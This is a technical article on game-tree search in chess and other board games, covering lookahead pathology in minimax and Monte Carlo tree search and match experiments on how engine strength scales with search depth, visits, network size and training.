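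Stockfish's scale is also roughly related to game value. If perfect players used a perfect evaluation, the expected score plotted against it would be a step, with 0.5 for every drawn position and 1 for every won one. When Stockfish plays itself, the curve is already nearly flat around 0.00 and above +2.00, and the developers expect the draw rate at 0.00 to approach 100% as engines improve. At +1.00, in the middle of the rise, Stockfish wins half its games and draws the rest, so this is where the evaluation is least useful for telling whether a position is won or drawn.

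## Theory: when looking further ahead helps and when it adds error

An engine searches because positions several plies ahead should be easier to judge than the one on the board. Exchanges are over by then, and some lines have reached mate. But minimax treats its evaluations of those positions as exact. It uses the highest of several estimates as if it were an estimate of the highest value. Abramson calls this kind of substitution "a cardinal sin of statistics" in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013). Searching deeper can remove or add errors, depending on the game.

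### Two moves and an evaluation that errs one time in ten

Suppose White has two legal moves and every position is either won or lost for White. The evaluation mislabels each position one time in ten, independently of the others. A one-ply search labels the current position won if the evaluation labels either of the next two positions won. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) gives formulas for how often the search's label is wrong.

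If White has two moves, and each position is independently labelled won or lost with a 0.1 probability of error, the effect of searching one move ahead depends on the true values of the moves. If both moves lose, a single wrong label makes White's position look won, which happens with probability $1-0.9^2 = 0.19$. If both moves win, the search errs only when both labels are wrong, with probability $0.1^2 = 0.01$. If one move wins and the other loses, the search errs when the winning move is labelled wrongly and the losing move correctly, with probability $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Labelling the current position without search is wrong with probability 0.10, so whether search reduces the error on average depends on how common each case is.

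A wrong label matters only if it makes the engine choose a losing move when the other move wins. If the engine breaks ties at random, its chance of choosing the losing move in that case is the average of the error rates for the two positions it compares. Applying the formulas repeatedly gives the chance of a mistake at each search depth. The table shows the results for two extreme games. In the unforgiving game, every won position has exactly one winning move. In the forgiving game, only the first position has this property, and every later move by the winning side keeps the win.

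| Search depth in plies | Chance of the losing move, unforgiving game | Chance of the losing move, forgiving game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.003 |

The evaluation is equally accurate in both games, which differ only in how won and lost positions are arranged. In the forgiving game, the winning side has a second winning move if the evaluation misjudges the first, so most errors don't reach the root of the search tree. The winning side in the unforgiving game has only one winning move, so an error in evaluating it can reach the root.

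### The best of many noisy scores

With numerical evaluations, choosing the maximum also produces a bias. Suppose $n$ moves are equally good and the evaluation adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each. The highest score then exceeds the true value on average by

$$\sigma\, n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. This comes to about $0.85\sigma$ for 3 moves and $2.04\sigma$ for 30. If the noise has a standard deviation of 50 centipawns, the best of 30 equal moves looks about a pawn better than it is.

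The noise makes a good move harder to find when there are more alternatives. If one move is better than all the others by $\sigma$, an engine that picks the move with the highest score finds it about 63% of the time among 3 moves, but only about 18% among 30.

The bias does no harm if it is the same for every move the engine compares. Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko studied the ending of king and rook against king, and found that deeper search could make the evaluations less accurate but the choice of move better. Zuckerman and colleagues explain that the bias was similar across the positions at the end of the search and so preserved their order. The maximum of several scores also varies less than a single score, with a standard deviation of about $0.75\sigma$ for three equal moves. Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2007), in *Zakaj preiskovati globlje?* (Slovene for "Why search deeper?"), attribute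 the benefit of deeper search to this reduction in error.

The bias does affect the choice when the lines differ in how many good moves they offer. Suppose one of White's moves leaves Black 30 equally good replies and another leaves 3. In a two-ply search the first looks $2.04\sigma$ worse than it is and the second only $0.85\sigma$ worse, so White will tend to choose the second even if the first is better by $\sigma$. The search therefore favours positions in which the opponent has few options. This is often sensible in chess, and it probably explains why minimax can be useful even when the evaluations are completely random, as Beal's *The Nature of Minimax Search* (1999) reports. Random numbers contain no information about who is winning, but the largest of many tends to be higher than the largest of a few, so the search in effect measures mobility.

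### Artificial games in which deeper search plays worse

Around 1980, Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently tried to work out how much minimax should gain from searching deeper. Both found that searching deeper should make the chosen move worse on average, an effect called lookahead pathology.

Beal assumed a tree in which every position has $b$ moves and is either won or lost. Evaluation errors are rare and independent, and the share $k$ of positions lost for the player to move is the same at every level. A position is lost only if all $b$ moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, so $k = (1-k)^b$. His result for the effect of one ply of search on the average error simplifies to multiplication by

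$$\frac{bk}{1-k}$$

In Beal's model, each ply of search multiplies the rate of rare errors by 1.24 if every position has 2 moves, by 2.37 if it has 20 and by 2.82 if it has 40. With 20 moves, four plies of search would make a rare error about 32 times as common. Beal knew that chess programs played better when they searched deeper, so he concluded that his model was missing something essential about real games.

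Nau proved that for a large class of games pathology, where deeper search leads to worse moves, is inevitable once each position has enough moves. His main example was a game invented by Judea Pearl, played on a square board filled at random with 1s and 0s. One player splits the board vertically into equal parts and keeps one, the other does the same horizontally with what is left, and they alternate until a single square remains. The horizontal splitter wins if that square holds a 1. A natural evaluation is to count the 1s still on the board. Nau showed that this count predicts the winner fairly accurately, and more accurately as the board shrinks, but that deeper search still led to worse moves in large enough games.

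Zuckerman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a similar evaluation on 11-turn games with two choices per turn. Minimax lost roughly 10% of its accuracy by the time it searched seven plies. Searching all 11 plies gave perfect play because the search then reached the actual results.

The evaluation gets more accurate as the game goes on, but each maximum or minimum adds error, so searching deeper helps only if accuracy improves enough to compensate. According to Abramson, Pearl calculated that accuracy would need to improve by more than 50% with every level of the tree, but few evaluation functions improve that much.

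### Why chess mostly escapes

In Pearl's game, each square is filled independently, so knowing that one position is won gives little information about its siblings, the other positions reachable from the same parent. In chess, a side that is a rook ahead will usually still be winning after most of its legal moves. Beal added this similarity between siblings to his model in 1982 by assuming that in a fraction $f$ of cases all the moves from a position lead to the same result. With 16 moves per position, the error in his model grows by a factor of about 2.2 per ply when $f = 0$. At about $f = 0.3$ the error stays the same, and at $f = 0.5$ each ply cuts it to about 0.4 of its previous size.

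Beal then measured the clustering in the ending of king and pawn against king, a tiny part of chess that he chose because complete data let him check it exactly. Of roughly 20,000 positions with the pawn on a rook's file, 2,870 had moves leading to different results. If the results were independent, about 15,000 would have. The fraction $f$ was between 0.7 and 0.8 depending on the pawn's file, well above the break-even point. Nau reached the same conclusion by adding clustering to Pearl's game. When he altered the game so that nearby squares tended to have similar values, the pathology disappeared.

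Pearl suggested a different explanation, that chess games can end early. Mates and other immediate finishes give some positions in the middle of the tree exact values, and a deeper search finds more of them. Pearl called these positions traps, but they help minimax and are different from the shallow traps that cause trouble for MCTS. In Pearl's game every line has the same length, but some positions are decided before the end. For example, a full row of 1s wins for the horizontal splitter, who can keep that row at every turn.

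Abramson used this to test the idea in an experiment first presented in 1985. The experiment compared an evaluation that only counted 1s with one that also recognised a full row or diagonal of 1s as a certain win for the horizontal splitter and a full column of 0s as a certain loss. For each setting, the horizontal splitter played 100 random games at various search depths against an opponent who looked only at the next move. The second evaluation was not pathological in any setting where the simple count was. It also won more games in a 12-level version where the simple count was weak but not pathological, with 90 wins against 66 at the deepest search. The experiment covered only a few board sizes, and with 100 games per setting, small differences could be due to chance, but a gap of 24 wins is too large for that.

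Chi and Nau (2013), in *Predicting the Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree Searching*, found that early endings don't always favour minimax. They used small versions of kalah, an African game of sowing stones into pits, and compared minimax with the product rule, which treats evaluations as independent probabilities of winning and multiplies them. Under rules that let the game end early, the product rule was better at four of the six depths tested. When they removed the early endings, minimax was significantly better at five of the six. They did not measure whether deeper minimax was worse than shallow minimax, so their findings don't refute Abramson's result.

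The rate at which the evaluation misordered sibling positions predicted the winner in their experiments. They estimated the probability that a position is won given that its sibling is lost but scores at least as high. This probability was 0.23 in the version that suited minimax best and 0.30 in the version that suited it least.

A finely graded evaluation may also help. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) reports that models with only two values tend to be pathological, while a model with real-valued scores is not. Repeated maximising and minimising removes the extreme scores, so an evaluation with few distinct values soon has only two left. This happens faster when each position has more moves.

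### Pathology inside real games

In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) used simulations to bring these explanations together. They varied the number of moves available in each position, the similarity of neighbouring positions and the number of distinct evaluation scores. Pathology was most likely, and most severe, with many moves, little similarity and few scores. They regarded several other proposed causes as special cases of low similarity.

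Tests on real games also found cases where deeper search led to worse decisions. In two chess endgames, deeper search helped overall but was counterproductive in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions. In Kalah, with rules modified to give every position the same number of moves, it was counterproductive throughout the game when that number was high enough. In the sliding-tile 8-puzzle, which has no opponent, it was counterproductive in 19.7% of positions.

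Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every interesting game should have such positions. If both players can win, some positions must be lost for the player to move whatever they play, and in those positions misjudging a single move makes the position look won. They assume independent errors and show only that the error can grow locally, not how often this changes the move chosen at the top of the tree.

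As a remedy, they also proposed estimating the error alongside the value and ignoring the search wherever the direct evaluation is more reliable. In the two-move example, the program would keep the direct label, which has an error of 0.10, instead of the searched label, which has an error of 0.19. In Pearl's game, this method made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax at seven plies. Nau, Purdom and Tzeng (2013), in *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax*, had earlier tried a compromise between minimax and the product rule. At six plies in Pearl's game, the compromise won 73% of the pairs of games in which one method won from both sides. The paper also cites a study of Othello in which minimax did markedly better than either alternative.

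These methods need a value or an error estimate for every position, which rules out alpha-beta pruning, so an engine using one of them would search far less deeply in the same time. Where deeper search usually helps, the lost depth outweighs the method's benefit.

Beal's own suggestion, which fits existing engines better, is to stop the search where the direct evaluation of a position agrees with the result of a one-ply search, and to continue where they disagree. If the two have independent errors, each with probability $p$, the probability that both are wrong is only about $p^2$. Beal pointed out that following captures until the position is quiet, as Shannon proposed, is a special case in which the evaluation is the material count.

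### When more visits mislead MCTS

Monte Carlo tree search averages evaluations, so the minimax results do not carry over directly. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, investigated UCT, the standard version without a policy network. It visits the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n(a)}}$$

with the symbols as before. Earlier work had proved that UCT finds the best move in the limit of unlimited visits, though in the worst case this can take longer than exponential time in the depth of the tree. Neither result rules out the choice getting worse along the way.

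Nguyen and Ramanujan built artificial games, called critical win-loss games, in which they could set how easily a player can lose a won position. Every position is either won or lost, and every move from a lost position loses. From a won position, one randomly selected move is guaranteed to keep the win, and each of the others loses it with probability $\gamma$, the critical rate. At $\gamma = 0$ every move from a won position keeps the win, and at $\gamma = 1$ only one does.

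Their theorem says that at $\gamma = 1$ a UCT search with a budget of $N$ visits will show pathology, even if it knows the exact value of every position it visits, provided that

$$c \ge \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\ln N}}$$

For 1,000 visits, the theorem requires $c$ to be at least about 8,500, whereas ordinary values are around 1 because $Q$ lies between 0 and 1. With a constant that large, the evaluations have no effect on where the search goes, so it spreads its visits evenly and fills in the tree level by level.

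The averages then lose the information in the evaluations. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and White is to move in a won position, with one winning move and one losing move. If every later position also has two moves, the share of positions won for White changes as follows.

| Plies after White's move | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
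| 3 | 75% | 63% |
| 4 | 38% | 31% |
| 5 | 69% | 66% |
| 6 | 34% | 33% |

The gap halves with each ply. Deep levels contain most of the positions and dominate the average, so the overall difference soon becomes smaller than the random variation caused by which positions the search visits on its last, incomplete level. Minimax with exact values would choose correctly here at any depth.

The experiments suggest that pathology also occurs in less extreme settings. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings, gave the search between 10 and 100,000 visits, and drew the evaluations at random from the scores that Stockfish 13 gives to winning and losing chess positions. At $\gamma = 1$, more visits led to worse decisions for every exploration constant and number of moves they tried. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the effect appeared mainly with many moves and large constants, and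 at $\gamma = 0.5$ it was almost absent. When they replaced the noisy values with exact ones, the effect remained only with high exploration.

Alpha-beta search was also pathological in these games, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above. The evaluations were finely graded, so fine grading alone does not prevent pathology. However, the experiment drew each position's score independently given its true value, whereas the errors of a real evaluation function tend to be similar in similar positions.

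### How unforgiving is chess?

To estimate critical rates in chess, Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled positions 10 and 36 plies into games, some played with random moves and some with moves chosen at random from Stockfish's top three. They used the sign of a 20-ply Stockfish search as a stand-in for the true value. For each position where the player to move was ahead, the critical rate was the share of the other moves that reversed the sign. About 40–50% of the sampled positions had a critical rate above 0.9. Later in the game, most positions had a rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9.

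The measurement has no category for draws, so this figure doesn't by itself show that a large part of chess lies in the region where their artificial games are pathological. Suppose White is 0.20 ahead with 30 legal moves, and 28 of them lead to evaluations slightly below zero. The critical rate is 28/29, or 0.97, even though the position may be a draw after any of those 28 moves. Equal Stockfishes draw almost every game from a position evaluated at 0.00, so many of the recorded sign changes in balanced positions probably don't change the game value. The figure is better read as the share of positions in which nearly every alternative gives up the advantage, however small.

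The artificial games also keep $\gamma$ constant throughout. But a chess game can move from a sharp exchange, where only one move avoids losing, to an ending where almost any move wins. The forgiving positions later in a line can cancel errors that would pass through the sharp ones.

### Shallow traps

MCTS has a more familiar weakness in tactical games. Earlier work by Ramanujan, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman found that UCT, a form of MCTS, tends to misjudge shallow traps, which are positions where the opponent can force a win within a few plies.

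Suppose one of White's moves leads to a position with 20 replies. After 19 of them White's expected score is 0.8, but the remaining reply wins for Black. White also has a safe move worth 0.6. Minimax rejects the risky move as soon as it finds the loss. MCTS begins by trying the replies roughly evenly, which gives the risky move an average of 0.76. The average falls below 0.6 only when the winning reply has received more than a quarter of the visits to that position. If the loss becomes visible only a few plies later, the search must also establish that none of White's defences works, and until it does, it scores the winning reply much like the others.

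A shallow trap can occur without lookahead pathology. In this example the search is slow, but it eventually corrects the mistake with more visits. In a pathological game, a search with 10,000 visits may choose badly where one with 100 would choose well.

### From models to engines

In theory, a minimax search that reaches the end of every line plays perfectly, and UCT eventually finds the best move. At the depths real engines reach, nothing guarantees that another ply or another thousand visits will improve the move, but the models show which conditions make improvement more or less likely.

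Calculating the effect for Stockfish or KataGo would require knowing how often their evaluations are wrong and how the errors in neighbouring positions are related. Measuring either requires game values, which are unknown for most positions. Independent errors are the easiest to analyse but the least realistic. If an evaluation misjudges a whole type of position in the same way, the search returns the same wrong evaluation until some line leads out of that type of position, so the errors neither multiply as in Beal's first model nor cancel as in the forgiving game.

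The engines also search differently from the theoretical models. Stockfish extends some lines and cuts others short, and KataGo's policy network concentrates visits on a few moves, which is nearly the opposite of the even spread in Nguyen and Ramanujan's theorem. Nguyen and Ramanujan advise plotting decision quality against the amount of search for the game in question before relying on more search.

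## Match experiments: how strength grows with search and with better networks

Experimenters can measure how search and evaluation each affect an engine's strength by playing versions of the engine that differ in only one of the two against each other. In most published experiments, more search and better evaluation both make an engine stronger. The gain from extra search usually shrinks as the players improve, and some larger networks have played worse than smaller ones.

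### One more ply

In 1982 Ken Thompson had Belle, then the world computer chess champion, play matches against itself in which one side searched a ply deeper than the other. Averaged over depths from 3 to 8 plies, the extra ply added 246 Elo. A second experiment a year later, at depths of up to 9 plies, gave 217. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists later experiments in which three other programs, Hitech, Phoenix and The Turk, gained between 195 and 228 Elo per ply over similar depths. At 200 Elo per ply, the deeper version scores about three points out of four. These experiments showed no clear sign that the gain shrinks with depth, although almost everyone had expected it to.

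Heinz objected that the matches were too short to show whether the gain stayed constant. Thompson's matches had 20 games each. A version that scores 15 points out of 20 is 191 Elo ahead according to the Elo formula, but by Heinz's method the 95% interval runs from about 40 to about 480. Intervals that wide cannot distinguish a constant gain from one that halves. Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

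He then ran such an experiment with Fritz 6, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. The depths were nominal, since the program still searched some lines further and cut others short, as in normal play. To check that the set of openings was fair, he first played 2,500 games between two identical copies, and White scored 51.4%. The table gives the deeper version's results in the seven matches.

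| Depths in plies | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 |

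The gain per ply halved between the second match and the last. By Heinz's confidence intervals, each of the last four steps added less strength than either of the first two.

Draws account for part of the decline. The deeper version lost about one game in nine at almost every depth, while many of its wins turned into draws. It won 85% of the decisive games in the second match and 75% in the last. Those shares correspond to an Elo advantage of about 300 falling to 190, a drop of a little over a third.

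Andreas Junghanns, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues, who ran the experiment with The Turk, had suggested that earlier matches might hide diminishing returns because chess programs made many mistakes and played unusually long games against themselves, giving even a slightly better player many chances to win. Heinz doubted that their evidence would pass a strict statistical test.

Deeper search keeps changing the chosen move at a nearly constant rate. Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn had the program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. From the ninth ply on, each additional ply changed the preferred move in about 15–17% of positions. Heinz found a steady rate of about 15% at depths of up to 16 plies with his program, DarkThought. If later plies change the move about as often but win fewer extra games, the later changes probably matter less, and many may be between moves with the same game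 value.

None of these matches shows lookahead pathology on average. They cannot rule it out in particular kinds of position, because a match score combines the effects of thousands of decisions.

### More visits for the same network

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) measured how search affects the strength of a modern engine of the AlphaZero type. Braun trained a network with 6.3 million parameters for two and a half days on one computer with eight graphics cards. Using different numbers of visits per move, the network then played matches against Stockfish 13. Stockfish could examine only a fixed number of positions per move, and Braun took its rating at each limit from an earlier calibration. Each match had 100 games, with each side playing 50 openings once as White and once as Black.

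| Visits per move | Stockfish's positions per move | Draws | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy network only) | 1,000 | 24% | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 10,000 | 18% | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 48% | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 44% | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 56% | 3,251 | 137 |

Each doubling of the search added about 140 Elo between 100 and 1,000 visits, but only about 40 between 10,000 and 100,000. Each rating has a margin of about 50 points either way, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the decline is much larger than the margin. The larger searches also followed several lines at once to save time, which reduces strength somewhat because the search chooses each line without the results of the others.

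The scores imply the ratings that Braun used for Stockfish itself. Doubling Stockfish's limit from 10,000 to 20,000 positions raised its rating by about 230 Elo, and doubling it from 100,000 to 200,000 raised it by about 130. These searches are tiny compared with normal use. Stockfish's developers say the engine examines over 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware, so it would finish a search of 200,000 positions in less than a millisecond. Doubling a search of several seconds could raise Stockfish's rating by far less.

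### Networks with and without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) compared several engines with and without search in one tournament. They also trained their own networks to see how much of Stockfish's strength a network could reproduce without searching.

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" describes transformers, the type of network used in language models, trained to predict a player's winning percentage after a given move. The training data came from about 530 million positions in 10 million Lichess games. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds analysing each legal move, and its evaluations were converted to winning percentages with the Lichess formula. The largest network had 270 million parameters. To play, it rates every legal move and picks the highest, without looking at any replies.

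The tournament included three versions each of Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero. The first played the move that the policy network gave the highest probability. The second used only the value network, rating the position after each legal move and choosing the move with the best result. The third combined the two networks in a normal MCTS search with 400 visits. Stockfish was included twice, once with 50 milliseconds for each legal move separately, as in the training data, and once with 1.5 seconds for the whole position. The total time is about the same in both cases, since a typical position has about 30 legal moves.

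Each pair of players played 400 games, starting from a standard collection of openings. Ruoss and colleagues also gave every player 10,000 chess puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if the player found the whole sequence of moves.

| Player | Search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | None beyond the legal moves | 1992 | 82.0% |
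| AlphaZero | 400 visits | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | None beyond the legal moves | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 visits | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | None | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | None | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
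| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 s for the position | 2935 | 100.0% |

A search of 400 visits added 440 Elo to Leela's value network and 478 to AlphaZero's. Without search, Leela's network was 426 Elo stronger than AlphaZero's. Search reduced this advantage only slightly, to 388 Elo when both had 400 visits. Leela's network without search was only 52 Elo weaker than AlphaZero's with 400 visits. The ratings have margins of error of 15 to 25 points.

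The 270-million-parameter transformer finished 412 Elo below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training targets. Enlarging the network from 9 to 136 million parameters gained 234 Elo, but doubling it to 270 million gained only 40 more. Ruoss and colleagues left open whether still larger networks would close the gap. The network receives only the current position, so it cannot account for draws by repetition. In clearly won positions it sometimes switched plans from move to move without finishing the game, so the group had Stockfish choose among the network's best moves in those positions.

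Stockfish gained 224 Elo when it could divide its 1.5 seconds freely among moves instead of spending the same time on every move, including those that give away the queen. An ordinary alpha-beta search quickly rejects most moves and spends its time on the serious candidates.

Puzzle scores near the top of the range are a poor substitute for matches. AlphaZero with search, Leela's value network and the largest transformer all solved between 95% and 96% of the puzzles, but their tournament ratings ranged from 2299 to 2470.

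### Why the transformer has two ratings

The 270-million-parameter transformer also played on Lichess, where it was rated 2299 against other programs and 2895 against humans. Ruoss and colleagues set their tournament's rating scale so that the network's tournament rating was 2299 as well.

The transformer's rating of 2895 against humans cannot be compared with the other ratings in the table. It would place the transformer above Leela with 400 visits, which is rated 2858. But in the tournament where the two met, Leela finished 559 rating points higher, a lead that predicts a score of about 96% against the transformer. Because only rating differences are meaningful, the scales of two pools need not align if their members rarely play each other.

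Ruoss and colleagues gave two further possible reasons for the gap of almost 600 points. Humans tend to resign lost positions, but programs play on and benefit when the transformer fails to finish the game. Programs may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do. If so, the gap is partly real, because the transformer does better against humans than against programs.

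### Can search make up for a smaller network?

Braun trained a network with 470,000 parameters, about a thirteenth as many as the main network, on positions from the main network's self-play. The small network reached 2,873 with 100,000 visits per move. The main network had reached 2,925 with 1,000 visits, so a hundred times as much search did not quite make up for the difference in size.

The effect of search on the gap between two networks varied. In one of Braun's comparisons, a small network trailed its larger teacher by 176 Elo when both had 25 visits and by 258 when both had 250. The main network's lead over the 470,000-parameter one was 417 Elo at 10,000 visits and 378 at 100,000, a change within the margins of error. Deeper search did not come close to removing the better network's advantage in either case.

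With equal visits, the larger network uses more computing time. When Braun gave the small network in the first comparison 58 visits against its teacher's 25, so that both used about the same computing time, its deficit fell from 176 Elo to 38. An engine that has to move quickly can therefore do almost as well with a weaker but faster evaluation, which is also the reasoning behind NNUE.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured a general rate at which training can be traded for search in Hex. Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks of different widths and depths, for different lengths of time, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 versions of these networks during training. Versions trained on the same board size played each other, with 1,024 games for each pair. The strongest also played MoHex, which plays perfectly on these boards and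 whose rating Jones set to zero. On 9×9, the best networks did about as well as MoHex.

The best networks gained about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in training computation until they came close to perfect play. A player with twice the training of its opponent won about two games out of three. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the training needed for perfect play by seven.

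Jones then varied the size of the search on the 9×9 board. For the same playing strength, ten times the training replaced about fifteen times the search. If $C$ is the computation spent on training and $S$ the computation spent on each move, two players of equal strength satisfy approximately

$$\frac{S_2}{S_1} = \left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^{1.18}$$

because $10^{1.18}$ is about 15. Suppose a player needs 450 units of computation per move to reach some rating. With ten times the training, it needs 30 units, and with a hundred times the training, 2. The exchange ends when the search has shrunk to a single position.

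Training happens once, but the engine searches before every move. If the first player's training used as much compute as 10 million of its moves, training ten times as much would use the compute of another 90 million. The better-trained player saves 420 of the 450 units of compute on each move, so it makes up for the extra training after about 96 million moves. For someone who plays a few hundred games, more search takes much less compute than more training.

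Jones had expected search to need even less compute relative to training, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network over all the positions that might arise. The rate at which search can replace training was measured in one game on small boards, and no comparable measurement shows that it holds for chess or Go.

### Larger networks that play worse

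Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, tested the effect of network size in Connect Four and in Pentago, in which players try to get five marbles in a row on a 6×6 board and rotate a quarter of it each turn. They trained each size of network six times and gave every player 300 visits per move. In Connect Four, a network with $N_1$ parameters scored against one with $N_2$ approximately

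$$E = \frac{1}{1+(N_2/N_1)^{0.88}}$$

A network twice as large as its opponent thus scored about 65%, and one ten times as large about 88%. The exponent for Pentago was almost the same, at 0.87. The trend ended only when players approached perfection. The largest Connect Four networks came within 10 Elo of a perfect solver. Neumann and Gros got nearly the same result when they rated the networks using only games against the solver and deliberately weakened versions of it, which they did to check that the trend was not peculiar to games between similar networks.

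Stronger networks did not always evaluate positions more accurately. Neumann and Gros generated Connect Four positions by playing random moves, used the solver to label them as wins, draws or losses, and compared the labels with the value networks' estimates. As network size increased, the average error fell slightly and then rose, and large networks did about as badly as small ones.

A later study, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), used the solver to label positions from the networks' own training games. On these positions, larger networks were clearly closer to the true game values. The difference is most likely due to random play leading to positions that competent players rarely reach. A network can therefore be wrong about many positions without losing games, as long as neither the game nor the search reaches them.

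The same study found that ratings in checkers and Oware rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware is a board game in which players sow seeds around twelve pits and capture some of their opponent's seeds. The networks still had room to improve, since Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings.

Checkers and Oware remove pieces as play goes on, so games tend to finish in a small set of similar positions. For example, two kings alone on a checkers board can be arranged in only 992 ways. In Connect Four and Pentago the board fills up, and late positions rarely repeat. Neumann and Gros ranked the positions in the training games by how often they occurred. In Oware, the hundred most frequent positions all came from the opening, but beyond about rank 160, more than 80% came from the end of the game.

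They then compared each network's estimates with the results of the games. Larger Oware networks were more accurate on late positions and less accurate on early ones. A better evaluation helps little in late positions, because they have few continuations and a search can often reach the end of the game. Early positions are too far from the end for that, so the player depends more on the network.

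The largest network's error on early positions fell at first, then rose towards the end of training. Neumann and Gros suggested this happens because the results of early positions change as the players improve, while the results of late positions stay the same. As the network adjusts to changing targets, it may lose what it learned about openings but keep what it learned about endings.

The decline in strength is well established for these networks, but the evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Removing all late positions from the training data did not solve the problem. The pattern was also harder to see in checkers, and the analysis left out positions that occurred only once, which made up most of the data. In their earlier study, Neumann and Gros saw the same failure in Oware and attributed it to the way the program presented the board to the network, as counts of seeds. They do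 not expect the same pattern of positions in Go, which usually ends with a full board, or in chess, where checkmate can come with many pieces left.

### Better training scores, weaker play

Braun's experiments in chess give more direct evidence that a closer fit to the training data does not guarantee stronger play. Training began with a small, fast network while a larger one learned from the same games in the background. At first, the program switched networks when the larger one had the lower training loss. It once switched to a network about 270 Elo weaker than the one it replaced.

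The larger network had trained for extra rounds on the same stored positions, which partly explained its lower loss but did not improve its play. Braun replaced the rule with matches in which the candidate had to score at least 48% against the current network twice in a row.

Another attempt varied the number of visits each position received during self-play, based on a prediction of how much search it needed. For about the same total effort, the resulting move probabilities agreed better with those of a deep search than those from equal visits did. But networks trained on them were 60 to 100 Elo weaker than networks trained the ordinary way. Braun suggested that many of the new training targets were easy to predict, so they agreed with the deep search but taught the network little.

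Braun's program also had a problem with endings, nearly the opposite of the one in Oware. To stop very long endings from dominating the data, an early version left them out of training and searched them less. The network then often had a winning position but failed to win before the program's limit on game length. At the worst stage, about 30% of games reached the limit, and more than a third of the new training positions were labeled with an estimate instead of a real result. The program recovered after Braun restored the endings and changed several other settings, so how much each change helped is unknown.

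### Recent versions of Stockfish

Stockfish is much stronger than any of the programs in these experiments, but it is still improving. Its developers reported a gain of up to 50 Elo for version 16 over version 15. According to the release notes, version 18 gained up to 46 Elo over version 17, and version 19 gained up to 44 over version 18. Part of version 18's gain had already appeared in version 17.1, an intermediate release that gained up to 20 Elo over its predecessor. These figures are maximums, and the difference depends on the match conditions.

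A lead of 46 Elo corresponds to an expected score of 56.6 points out of 100. The developers also count game pairs, in which each version plays the same opening once with each colour. Version 18 won four times as many pairs as it lost. If every decided pair ended 1½–½, a score of 56.6% would mean it won about 35 pairs out of 100, lost 9 and tied 56. The improvement is easier to see in the ratio of won to lost pairs because that ratio leaves out the ties, which pull the overall score towards 50%.

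The figures do not show how much of the gain came from search and how much from evaluation. Both versions introduced a new network, but version 18 also had a search that corrects evaluations using patterns it finds as it runs, and version 19 removed a smaller second network that had performed poorly in some positions. To measure each contribution, the developers would have to play matches between all combinations of network and search.

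### What Elo leaves out

Elo assigns each player a single number, which assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C. Jones calls this assumption the system's central limitation. Suppose A scores 70% against B, B scores 70% against C, and C scores 70% against A. If they play equal numbers of games, all three have the same rating, and Elo predicts 50% for every match. Ratings from games among similar engines can also fail to reflect a weakness they all share, because none of them plays in a way that exposes it.

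Frequent draws make large differences in accuracy look small in Elo ratings. An engine that wins two games out of 100 and draws the rest is only 7 Elo ahead of its opponent, even though the opponent might make a losing mistake in one game out of 50 and the engine none.

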